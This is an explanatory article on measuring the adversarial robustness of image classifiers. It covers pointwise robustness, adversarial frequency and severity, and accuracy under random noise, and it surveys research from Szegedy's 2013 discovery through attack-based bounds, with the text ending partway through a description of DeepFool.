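# Pointwise robustness of neural networks and accuracy under random noise

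## Two questions about a perturbed input

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs are disturbed. For neural networks that classify images, researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways. Pointwise robustness is the distance from a given image to the nearest image that the network classifies differently. Accuracy under noise is the share of randomly disturbed images that the network still classifies correctly.

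A network can do very well on one measure and fail the other completely. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, includes an ordinary image network with 94.85% accuracy on undisturbed test images. With random noise of up to 3% of the brightness range added to the images it had classified correctly, the network kept the right label 97.64% of the time. When an attack algorithm chose small perturbations instead, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

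### Images as points in space

A classifier is a function that takes a list of d numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. Each is a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, frog or ship. Krizhevsky, who distributes the dataset, stores each image as 3,072 values, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue. For CIFAR-10, then, d is 3,072, and each image is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The stored values run from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The figures below use the rescaled values unless otherwise noted.

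A neural network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images for which the prediction matches the true label. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted label changes, so any path from an image that the network labels "cat" to one that it labels "dog" must cross it. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each test image lies, and a correctly classified image can be very close to the boundary.

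A perturbation is a list of 3,072 small numbers to add to the image, and a norm measures its size. Suppose a perturbation raises one value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the other 3,070 unchanged. Its L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Its L∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate, is 0.04.

The two norms are close here because only two values changed. If all 3,072 values change by 8/255, the L∞ norm is 8/255, or about 0.031, but the L2 norm is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74.

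The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x under a stated norm. Under L2 it is round, and under L∞ it is a cube centred on x, because each coordinate can change by up to ε independently. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the L∞ ball of radius 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10. A radius means little without its norm, because the corners of that cube lie at a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the image, far outside the L2 ball of the same radius.

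Random perturbations must be drawn from some distribution. Gaussian noise adds to each coordinate an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Uniform noise is drawn from a ball in which every point is equally likely. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) samples from L2 balls. Zhang and colleagues use the L∞ ball by default, so each coordinate's noise is drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε.

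Gaussian noise that looks mild in each pixel can still move an image a long way, because its typical length is σ√d, where σ is the standard deviation in each dimension and d is the number of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the length for σ = 0.1 as about 0.17 in three dimensions and about 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image.

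### What each question leaves open

Take an image x that the network classifies correctly.

**Does any input in the ball change the prediction?** The pointwise robustness ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network labels differently. If ρ(x) is larger than the ball's radius ε, the network gives every input in the ball the same label as x. If ρ(x) is smaller, at least one input in the ball gets a different label, and that input is an adversarial example if its true label is the same as that of x. Researchers also combine the ρ(x) of many inputs into statistics for a whole network.

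**How often does a random perturbation change the prediction?** The per-input failure probability p(x) is the chance that the network misclassifies x when it is perturbed by one random draw from the stated noise distribution. Zhang and colleagues work with the chance of a correct answer, 1 − p(x), and interpret it as a long-run frequency. If someone perturbs the same image repeatedly and independently, the share of correct answers approaches 1 − p(x). The average of 1 − p(x) over the test images is the accuracy under noise.

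The two answers are logically linked, but the link is asymmetric. If the noise never leaves the ball, a ρ(x) larger than ε means that p(x) is zero, and a single misclassified noisy copy proves that the ball contains an adversarial example. A thousand correctly classified noisy copies are much weaker evidence that it contains none, because the region of wrong answers can come very close to x and still fill almost none of the ball. Sutton and colleagues call this combination deterministically unstable and probabilistically stable. Gaussian noise weakens the link further because it is unbounded. At σ = 0.1, nearly every sample lies about 5.5 away from the image, so the absence of errors in an L2 ball of radius 0.5 gives almost no information about p(x).

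People also ask the two questions for different reasons. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes a German standard, DIN SPEC 92001-2, that classifies robustness by the cause of the disturbance. The standard treats robustness to inputs crafted by an opponent (adversarial robustness) as a matter of security, and robustness to disturbances with natural causes, such as deteriorating hardware (corruption robustness), as a matter of safety.

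Clean accuracy does not determine the answer to either question. The *PRBench* network is already an example for chosen perturbations, and an appendix to *PixelDefend* (2017) constructs one for random perturbations. It starts with a CIFAR-10 network that scores 92.0% on clean test images and 87.3% on copies with small random perturbations. A second model rates how improbable each image is, and the combined classifier returns a random label when that rating exceeds a threshold. Only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images exceed the threshold, compared with 9,874 of the perturbed ones. The combined classifier therefore scores about 90.6% on clean images and about 11.0% on perturbed ones, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. Nobody would deploy this classifier, but it shows that good clean accuracy doesn't guarantee tolerance of random noise.

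### One error set, two measurements

Ford and colleagues put both questions in terms of a single object. The error set is the set of all inputs that the network gets wrong. For a correctly classified x, ρ(x) is the distance from x to this set, and p(x) is the share of the noise distribution around x that the set covers. (For an image that the network already gets wrong, the distance to the error set is zero, although ρ(x) may be large: the network can be stable in its mistake.)

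They drew this for a CIFAR-10 image by taking a two-dimensional slice through input space. The slice passed through the clean image, an error found with Gaussian noise, and an error found with an attack (a search procedure for adversarial examples). The noise had σ = 0.04 and a typical length of 2.22, and the network wrongly labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog". The attack found an error at a distance of only 0.159, about fourteen times closer than a typical noisy copy. In the slice, both errors belonged to the same connected region. So the same error set can cover a negligible share of the noisy copies and still lie alarmingly close to the image, because of the geometry of high-dimensional space.

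### The assumption about the true label

Both measures count a changed prediction as a mistake, which is valid only if the true label has not changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state this assumption using a labelling oracle, an idealised function that returns the true label of any picture. They state that the oracle gives every input in the ball the same label as x. Ford and colleagues assume the same of their noisy images. Without this assumption, someone would have to relabel every perturbed copy.

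Whether the assumption holds depends on the norm and on ε. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They altered test images within an L∞ ball, trying to turn each digit into a different one, and showed the results to human labellers. They counted an alteration as a success if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

| Radius of the L∞ ball | Alterations by algorithm that changed the human label | Alterations by hand that changed the human label |
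|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Researchers had been using balls of this size as targets for robust networks. One network came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, it gives the correct original label to every image within a distance of 0.4. On the images that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand within that distance, it agreed with the human labellers 12% of the time. The proof was correct, and the network disagreed with people because it kept the original label on images they now read as another digit.

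The usual CIFAR-10 ball is much smaller, and the assumption holds more often there, but not always. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small human study on images that an attack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90%. Their network scored 74%. Bad labels therefore explain some of the network's errors, but it still does worse than people.

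Random noise is less likely to violate the assumption than a chosen perturbation of the same norm. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a goldfinch photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection. Replacing the bird with a pineapple takes a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm spreads over the whole picture, and the goldfinch is still visible. But noise can make the assumption doubtful too, if there is so much of it that no one can make out the picture.

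### The discovery of 2013

The contrast between chosen and random perturbations goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who also introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They tested the seemingly safe expectation that a network that generalises well should tolerate small perturbations, because these cannot change what an image shows. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation that would make the network give an image a different label of their choosing. The search was approximate, so a smaller perturbation might have existed.

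They generated such an example for every image they tried. The table gives their results for three MNIST networks. They measured a perturbation's size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is roughly σ for noise. Each image has 784 pixels, so multiplying this size by 28 gives the L2 norm.

| Network | Error on clean test images | Average size of chosen perturbations that left 0% accuracy | Error under Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | Error under Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 |
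|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

For the first network, chosen perturbations with an average L2 norm of about 1.6 produced an error on every image. Gaussian noise with a norm of about 8.4, five times as large, produced errors on 5% of them. These images came from the training set, which might make the networks look more accurate under noise than they are, but a second experiment on test images gave much the same result. Three networks with clean test error rates of 2.0% to 2.1% had error rates of 2.6% to 2.8% under noise with σ = 0.1, and 100% under chosen perturbations of about 0.06.

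Szegedy and colleagues then raised the noise to σ = 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. The effect also occurred with photographs. For AlexNet, an ImageNet network, the chosen perturbations averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, and the network classified all the altered pictures printed in the paper as "ostrich".

Perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues made for one MNIST network also raised the error of networks trained on entirely different images, which suggests that the vulnerability is not an accident of a particular training run. At their original size, the perturbations had a modest effect, with errors of 5% to 8%, compared with about 2.5% for Gaussian noise of similar size. After they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the errors rose to between 22% and 50%.

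They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image. They said they did not know how often such examples occur and left the question to later research.

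## The distance to the nearest changed prediction

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, so the existence of such examples couldn't distinguish a slightly fragile network from a very fragile one. Researchers trying to build more robust networks typically trained them against an attack and then counted the adversarial examples that the same attack still found. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) objected that a network can learn to resist one attack and be just as fragile under another. They proposed statistics based on the distance to the nearest changed prediction, which is a property of the network rather than of any attack.

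### Pointwise robustness, frequency and severity

Take a network f, an input x and a radius ε. The network is (x, ε)-robust if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within an L∞ distance of ε from x. Pointwise robustness is the radius at which this property breaks down:

ρ(x) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust}

The infimum ("inf") is the greatest number that does not exceed any member of a set. The definition uses it because there may be no smallest failing radius. Suppose that inputs are single numbers and a network labels everything up to 5 "cat" and everything above 5 "dog". For the input 2, the radius ε = 3 does not fail, because the ball ends exactly at 5, but every larger radius does. The failing radii therefore have no smallest member, and their infimum is 3.

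Bastani and colleagues then define two statistics for a whole network, where x is a random input from the data distribution:

- Adversarial frequency: AF(ε) = P[ρ(x) ≤ ε]
- Adversarial severity: AS(ε) = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε]

The full data distribution is unavailable, so researchers estimate AF(ε) and AS(ε) from a test set. The estimate of AF(ε) is the fraction of test inputs with ρ(x) ≤ ε, and the estimate of AS(ε) is the mean of ρ(x) over those inputs. Bastani and colleagues set ε to 20 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 0.078 on the rescaled one.

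Despite the name "severity", a smaller AS is worse. If AF is high and AS is close to ε, the network fails on many inputs, but mostly near the edge of the ball. If AF is low and AS is close to zero, the network rarely fails, but the failures are very close to the original inputs.

ρ(x) is defined as the exact distance, which usually takes too much computation to find. Wang and colleagues describe pointwise robustness as an upper bound because, in practice, the numbers come from attack algorithms. But the upper bound is the attack's estimate of ρ(x), not ρ(x) itself.

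### One curve, several rankings

Plotting AF(ε) against ε gives the cumulative distribution of ρ(x). The curve never falls, because an input that fails within 5 levels also fails within 10. A single reported AF is one point on this curve. The curves of two networks can cross, so the network with the lower AF at one ε can have the higher AF at another.

Suppose that every input of network C has ρ(x) = 10, while half the inputs of network D have ρ(x) = 2 and the other half 30. When ε increases from 5 to 20, C's AF rises from 0 to 100%, while D's stays at 50%. C therefore looks better at ε = 5 and D looks better at ε = 20. Which result matters depends on the perturbations that the network will face.

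This happens with real networks too. Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that it may explain the trade-off between clean accuracy and robust accuracy. An ordinary network is usually the best at ε = 0, where robust accuracy is the same as clean accuracy, and an adversarially trained network is better at the usual test radius. On this reading, the trade-off arises because the two networks are robust at different values of ε.

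### How a better network gets a worse severity

AS has a defect that AF lacks. Suppose we measure ρ(x) in pixel levels for the same six inputs on two networks and set ε to 20.

| | Distances for the six inputs | AF(20) | AS(20) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2, 6, 10, 18, 19, 30 | 5/6 | 11 | 14.2 | 14 |
| Network B | 2, 6, 10, 25, 26, 30 | 1/2 | 6 | 16.5 | 17.5 |

Network B is at least as robust as A at every input, and its AF is lower, as it should be. But its AS is 6, compared with 11 for A, which makes B look worse. This happens because AS averages only over the failures, and A's mildest failures, the fourth and fifth inputs, have moved past the threshold in B and dropped out of the average.

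Bastani and colleagues' results may include such a case. After they retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples, its estimated adversarial frequency (AF) improved from 7.15% to 5.03%, while its adversarial severity (AS) fell from 12.4 to 11.7. They advise treating frequency as more important and using severity to compare networks with similar frequencies.

We can also combine AF(ε) and AS(ε) by counting every distance above ε as exactly ε and averaging over all inputs, which gives ε − AF(ε) × (ε − AS(ε)). This capped mean can't fall when every distance stays the same or grows. It is 12.5 for network A and 13 for network B. For the digit classifier, it rises from 19.46 to 19.58, so the retraining helped slightly on this measure.

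### Means, medians and whole distributions

The ordinary mean and the median don't need a threshold, and both rank B above A, but they have other weaknesses. Network D has a mean of 16, although each of its inputs has a distance of either 2 or 30. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues also argue in *Robustness Margin* that the mean is a poor guide to individual inputs when distances vary widely or include outliers. The median is less sensitive to outliers, but it doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. If A's two smallest distances fell from 2 and 6 to 0.1, its median would still be 14.

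Kielhöfer and colleagues propose a low quantile instead. Their robustness margin is the largest ε that a correctly classified input withstands with probability 1 − σ, where σ is a permitted failure rate such as 5%. The user picks σ and reads the distance off the same curve. They argue that engineers are used to choosing acceptable failure rates and have much less idea which ε to choose. That seems right, but the user still has to work out whether perturbations of the resulting size will occur.

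The alternative is to report the whole distribution. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, did this for 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, using the correctly classified images among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. They used a verifier, a program that either proves that a ball contains no changed prediction or finds one. For each image, they searched a grid of radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, for the largest one that the verifier could prove safe.

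For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long right tail, so its mean is larger than its median by a factor of exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms. With s = 1, the mean is 65% above the median, which makes it too high an estimate of a typical image's robustness.

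It is unclear how general the log-normal shape is. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) tested whether approximate distances follow a normal distribution, which is symmetric, and did not reject normality for 25 of 34 networks. Both results rest on a statistical test that failed to reject a shape, and about 100 images per network is a small sample for distinguishing a mildly skewed distribution from a symmetric one. Bosman and colleagues also found that the distributions for most adversarially trained networks are not log-normal.

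Kielhöfer and colleagues could reliably pick out the more robust of two networks with 100 images if they assumed a log-normal shape, and needed at least 200 without it. That assumption is hardest to justify for networks trained to be robust. Using fewer images would help, because each training image took Bosman and colleagues roughly three and a half hours of processor time in their main setting. For networks that classify CIFAR-10 images or traffic signs, exact verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions.

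The full set of distances also contains information that a single number for the whole network cannot. Bosman and colleagues found that an image that is easy to attack on one network tends to be easy to attack on others, although there are exceptions and the correlation is weaker for test images. So ρ(x) depends partly on the image. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distributions of distances in MNIST classifiers mostly differ significantly between classes, so a network with a good overall figure can still be easier to attack on one digit than on the rest.

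### Three percentages with similar names

Papers often report robustness at a fixed ε as a single percentage, but the definition of that percentage varies. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly. Of these 90, 60 keep the same predicted label throughout the ε-ball around them, as do 8 of the 10 misclassified inputs.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the predicted label, over all inputs | (60 + 8) / 100 | 68% |
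| Robust accuracy, over all inputs | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Robustness among correctly classified inputs | 60 / 90 | 66.7% |

Bastani and colleagues' ρ(x) compares the network's labels only with each other, so the stability of the predicted label equals 1 − AF(ε) under their definition of AF. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) also defines local robustness without the true label. Tramèr and colleagues define robust error over all inputs and count an input as an error if the network gives any point in the ball around it a label other than the true one, so one minus robust error is robust accuracy. Bosman and colleagues include only correctly classified inputs in their distributions.

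The conventions are easy to confuse. Kielhöfer and colleagues state in a footnote that robust accuracy equals one minus the adversarial frequency. Under the 2016 definition, this would make 60% equal to 68%. The equation does hold if misclassified inputs get a distance of zero, as they do in some papers. Liang and colleagues, for example, define the distance as the smallest perturbation at which another class scores at least as high as the true class, which is zero for a misclassified input.

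Label stability exceeds robust accuracy by the share of inputs that the network misclassifies with a stable label, so the difference is never larger than the clean error rate. The difference is at most 0.92 percentage points for Bastani and colleagues' original digit classifier, which has 99.08% clean accuracy, and at most 8.69 points for their CIFAR-10 network, which has 91.31%.

The third convention can change a ranking because a network can raise its score by misclassifying hard inputs before any perturbation. If a network classifies 50 of 100 inputs correctly and keeps its prediction on 40 of those under every allowed perturbation, it scores 80% among correctly classified inputs, well above the 66.7% in the table, but its robust accuracy is only 40%. Multiplying the third figure by clean accuracy gives robust accuracy, so a paper that reports both leaves no ambiguity.

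### When a large distance is a bad sign

A classifier that gives every input the same label has no nearest changed prediction, so the set of failing radii is empty and its infimum is infinity by convention. Its AF is therefore zero at every ε, and its AS is undefined because there are no failures to average. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its label stability is 100%, both over all inputs and over the correctly classified ones, but its robust accuracy is only 10%.

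An obvious remedy is to report accuracy alongside ρ(x), or to use robust accuracy instead. The example also shows why it makes no sense to require a minimum ρ(x) everywhere in input space. According to Wang and colleagues, Leino and colleagues argue that any nondegenerate classifier has a decision boundary, and some inputs lie arbitrarily close to it. Their solution is to let the network abstain on some inputs. These inputs form a buffer between classes, so two inputs within a chosen distance of each other never get different labels, although the network may abstain on one of them.

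Accuracy on the test set doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network can classify every test image correctly and still keep the same label at points in the ball where the true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues call these errors invariance adversarial examples. In one case, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. The MNIST network with the 87% guarantee agreed with people on only 60% of the images altered by an algorithm, and on fewer of those altered by hand.

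They trace the problem to the norm. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different true label. For the goldfinch photograph, ε*(x) is at most 19, the L2 norm of the pineapple edit, but noise with a slightly larger norm leaves the goldfinch recognisable. No robustness radius rules out both kinds of error, because a network robust only up to ε*(x) may still misclassify the noisy goldfinch, and one robust to a larger radius must label an image of some other object "goldfinch".

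A distance that always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different true labels would fix this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could label each new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance examples than undefended ones. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses a simplified case in which one input feature agrees with the true label about 90% of the time and many others are only weakly correlated with it. Changes to the weak features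 reduce an ordinary classifier's robust accuracy to below 1% without changing the true label. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature, so an attack has to change that feature, which tends to change the true label too. The nearest changed prediction of a very robust network may therefore be correct.

This makes small values of ρ(x) easier to interpret than large ones. If ρ(x) is well below ε*(x), the network is too sensitive, but increasing ρ(x) is an improvement only up to ε*(x). Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was then the only vision task on which networks were robust in balls of meaningful size. Bartoldson and colleagues' study of attacked CIFAR-10 images suggests that the problem has since begun to affect photographs.

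### Norms, units and the choice of radius

The value of ρ(x) in one norm only loosely limits its value in another. For an input with d coordinates, the L2 distance to the nearest changed prediction is at least the L∞ distance and at most √d times as large. For CIFAR-10 that is a factor of up to 55, so the more robust of two networks in one norm can be the less robust in the other. Liang and colleagues note that networks trained against L∞ attacks do not achieve good robust accuracy under L2 attacks.

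The distance also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Dividing every pixel by 255 divides every L2 or L∞ distance by 255 and doesn't change any ranking. Rescaling coordinates by different amounts, however, can change which adversarial example is nearest. Suppose a prediction changes if one coordinate moves by 3 or another moves by 4. The nearest change is at distance 3, along the first coordinate. Halving the scale of the second coordinate puts the nearest change at distance 2, along the second coordinate, even though the network behaves exactly as before. Wang and colleagues report that some papers also divide each distance by the norm of the image before averaging. The result is a relative measure that isn't comparable with the raw distance.

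Liang and colleagues looked for a rigorous justification of the common L∞ radius, ε = 0.03, and found none. The usual argument, that the true label stays the same within the ball, would support many other values equally well. They also show that a radius of 0.5, which earlier work had used under a perceptual distance, was too large. This distance compares two images by the internal activations they produce in a trained network. For each of 85 ImageNet images, they found a changed prediction far inside that radius. The AF was therefore 100%, and a test at 0.5 could not have detected even a sizeable improvement in robustness.

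One recommendation is to report each input's distance to the nearest changed prediction instead of robust accuracy at a single ε. This removes the arbitrary radius and shows which inputs are fragile, but researchers still have to choose and state the norm and the scale.

### Distance in the latent space of a generative model

Another approach is to measure distance in the latent space of a generative model instead of in pixels. The model learns to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image, and the latent space is the space of all such codes. Some generative models can also turn an image back into a code. A small change to the code tends to alter something recognisable in the image, such as a facial feature, whereas small pixel changes mostly add patterns that no camera would produce.

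In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) adapt pointwise robustness, AF and AS to this space. They encode an image and move its code slightly towards the centre of the latent space, where codes are more probable. They then search for the smallest change to the code that makes the classifier mislabel the decoded image. Because the codes follow a Gaussian distribution, changes with a smaller L2 length are more probable as random noise, so the nearest error is also the most probable one.

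They train a separate generative model for each class and assume that whatever the "church" model produces is a church. This is still an assumption about the true label, but it relies on the generative model instead of the norm.

Buzhinsky and colleagues tested five classifiers on each of three tasks: MNIST digits, the gender of people in face photographs, and bedrooms versus churches. The table compares an ordinary classifier with one trained on noisy images, for the two photographic tasks. Each distance is a mean over all tested images, scaled by the square root of the number of dimensions. (They call the pixel-space mean "adversarial severity", although it isn't restricted to failures within a radius.)

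| Task and training | Clean accuracy | Mean distance in pixel space | Mean distance in latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 |
| Faces, with noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 |
| Scenes, ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.1062 |
| Scenes, with noise | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.0976 |

Training with noise multiplied the pixel distance by 3.5 for faces and by more than 5 for scenes, but the latent distance did not grow. Across the classifiers for these two tasks, latent distance rose with clean accuracy and had no positive association with pixel distance. On MNIST, however, the two distances rose together.

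If this holds more widely, a network can become much more robust to pixel perturbations without becoming more robust to natural variation in what a picture shows. But the evidence is limited. The classifiers were small, with about 300,000 trainable parameters, and the two photographic tasks had only two classes each. In one of the two settings for shrinking the code, about half of the altered faces contained visible artefacts, so some of the errors may be due to flaws in the generative model. The search also overestimates the distances, and Buzhinsky and colleagues knew of no experiments showing that their attack works as well on latent codes as on pixels.

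## Finding upper bounds with attacks

If an attack finds an input at a distance of 5 from x that the network labels differently from x, then ρ(x) is at most 5, because the nearest such input can't be farther away. This bound holds however the attack works, since anyone can run the network on the new input and check the label. A failed attack proves much less. If it finds no such input within a distance of 20, ρ(x) may be larger than 20, or the attack may have missed a closer input.

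Attacks can therefore overestimate a network's robustness but never underestimate it. The smallest distance an attack finds, ρ̂(x), is never smaller than ρ(x), so using ρ̂(x) in place of ρ(x) can only lower the adversarial frequency AF(ε) on a given test set. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

Estimates of adversarial severity can be too high or too low. Suppose two inputs have distances of 2 and 18, so AS(20) is 10. An attack that misses the change at distance 2 gives an estimate of 18, and an attack that misses the change at distance 18 gives an estimate of 2.

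### The linear-programming search of 2016

Most image networks contain many ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so it is always either on or off. As long as no ReLU switches, the network's scores are linear functions of the image, and finding the nearest changed prediction is a routine optimisation problem. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, far too many to search one by one. Bastani and colleagues search only the combination that occurs at x:

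1. Run the network on x and note the state of each ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input and a its output. If z ≤ 0 at x, require z ≤ 0 and a = 0 during the search. If z > 0 at x, require z ≥ 0 and a = z. (One formula in their paper prints the two outputs the wrong way round.)
2. Together, these requirements define a region around x in which the network is linear. The region is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
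3. Take the label with the second-highest score at x as the target, and require its score to be at least as high as every other label's.
4. Find the smallest t for which some input in the region meets the requirement on the scores and differs from x by at most t in every coordinate. This t is the L∞ distance to the nearest such input.

Every condition is a linear equation or inequality, so the whole problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

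The full program has at least one inequality for every ReLU, and most of them make no difference to the answer. Bastani and colleagues therefore start with the equations alone, solve that smaller problem and check which inequalities the solution violates. They add those and solve again, repeating until the solution violates none. The result is still exact because leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum, so a solution of the smaller problem that satisfies all the constraints is also optimal for the full one. This method reduced the time per MNIST image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

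The linear program is exact, but its answer is only an upper bound on ρ(x), because a closer change may lie outside the region or involve a different label. Suppose the input is a single number u, and the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" is

3 − u − 9 × max(−1 − u, 0)

At u = 0 the difference is 3, so the prediction is "cat". The ReLU's input is −1, so it is off, and keeping it off restricts the search to u ≥ −1. In that range the difference is 3 − u, which reaches zero at u = 3, so the linear program gives a distance of 3. Below −1 the ReLU switches on and the difference drops steeply, reaching zero at u = −1.5. The true distance is therefore 1.5, half the linear program's result.

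Bastani and colleagues expected the region around x to be a good place to search for adversarial examples because they accepted an earlier explanation that attributes such examples to the linear behaviour of networks. They tested this expectation by comparing their search with older ones.

### Three searches of the same network

The test network was LeNet, the MNIST digit classifier. The main comparison was with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which uses a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. It minimises a loss, which is low when the network scores the target label highly, plus the size of the perturbation multiplied by a constant c, and repeats this for different values of c. Both searches targeted the second-ranked label and took about the same time.

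Bastani and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on the examples from each search. In each round, they computed an adversarial example for every training image, added them to the training set and continued training. The table gives their results for ε = 20 pixel levels.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AF by L-BFGS | AF by linear program | AS by L-BFGS | AS by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
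| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples, one round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples, two rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples, one round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples, two rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

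For the original network, L-BFGS found perturbations within the radius that changed the prediction for 132 of the 10,000 test images, and the linear program found them for 715. A third method, the signed-gradient attack, succeeded on only one image. It takes a single step, changing each pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss at x. Using this attack alone would have given an estimated adversarial frequency of 0.01%.

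Two rounds of fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples reduce the estimated adversarial frequency by a quarter when it is measured with L-BFGS, but by only about 2.5% when it is measured with the linear program. Bastani and colleagues interpret this as the overfitting they had warned about. Their own method may have the same problem, because the fall from 7.15% to 5.03% was measured with the same search that supplied the training examples. Measured with L-BFGS, the frequency for the network fine-tuned on those examples also falls, from 1.32% to 1.12%, so the gain isn't purely an artefact. But 5.03% is only a lower bound on the true adversarial frequency, and a better search might have found a smaller gain.

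MNIST stores pixels as whole numbers, so a perturbation with fractional values can stop working once it is rounded. To reduce this problem, Bastani and colleagues counted an L-BFGS example only if the target label's score was higher than every other label's by at least a small margin. This requirement may account for a little of the gap between the searches. With a larger margin, L-BFGS would have found far fewer examples.

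The same method gave much worse results for a CIFAR-10 network with 91.31% accuracy. Its AF was 61.5% and its AS was 2.82 pixel levels, so many images were within about three levels of a changed prediction. One round of fine-tuning improved these figures only to 59.6% and 3.88, and lowered accuracy to 90.35%.

Even 61.5% was probably far too low. The RobustBench benchmark lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at a radius of only 8 levels. This is a different network, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a modern attack would have changed the predictions for nearly all the images.

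### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into two families. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It gives a distance for each input, and therefore an estimate of the whole AF curve. A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation within a given radius ε that raises the loss the most. It either succeeds or fails on each input, so it gives one point on the curve.

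Both kinds of attack use gradients, which describe how quickly a quantity changes as each coordinate of the input changes. Minimum-norm attacks solve a harder problem because they require the label to change. A label either changes or doesn't, so this requirement has no useful gradient, and each minimum-norm attack needs a smooth substitute for it.

**DeepFool** is a minimum-norm attack that treats the network as linear near the current point. Let g be the score of the original label minus the score of a rival label. The prediction changes when g falls below zero. If g were exactly linear, the shortest step to the boundary under the L2 norm would be

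δ = −g(x) ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²

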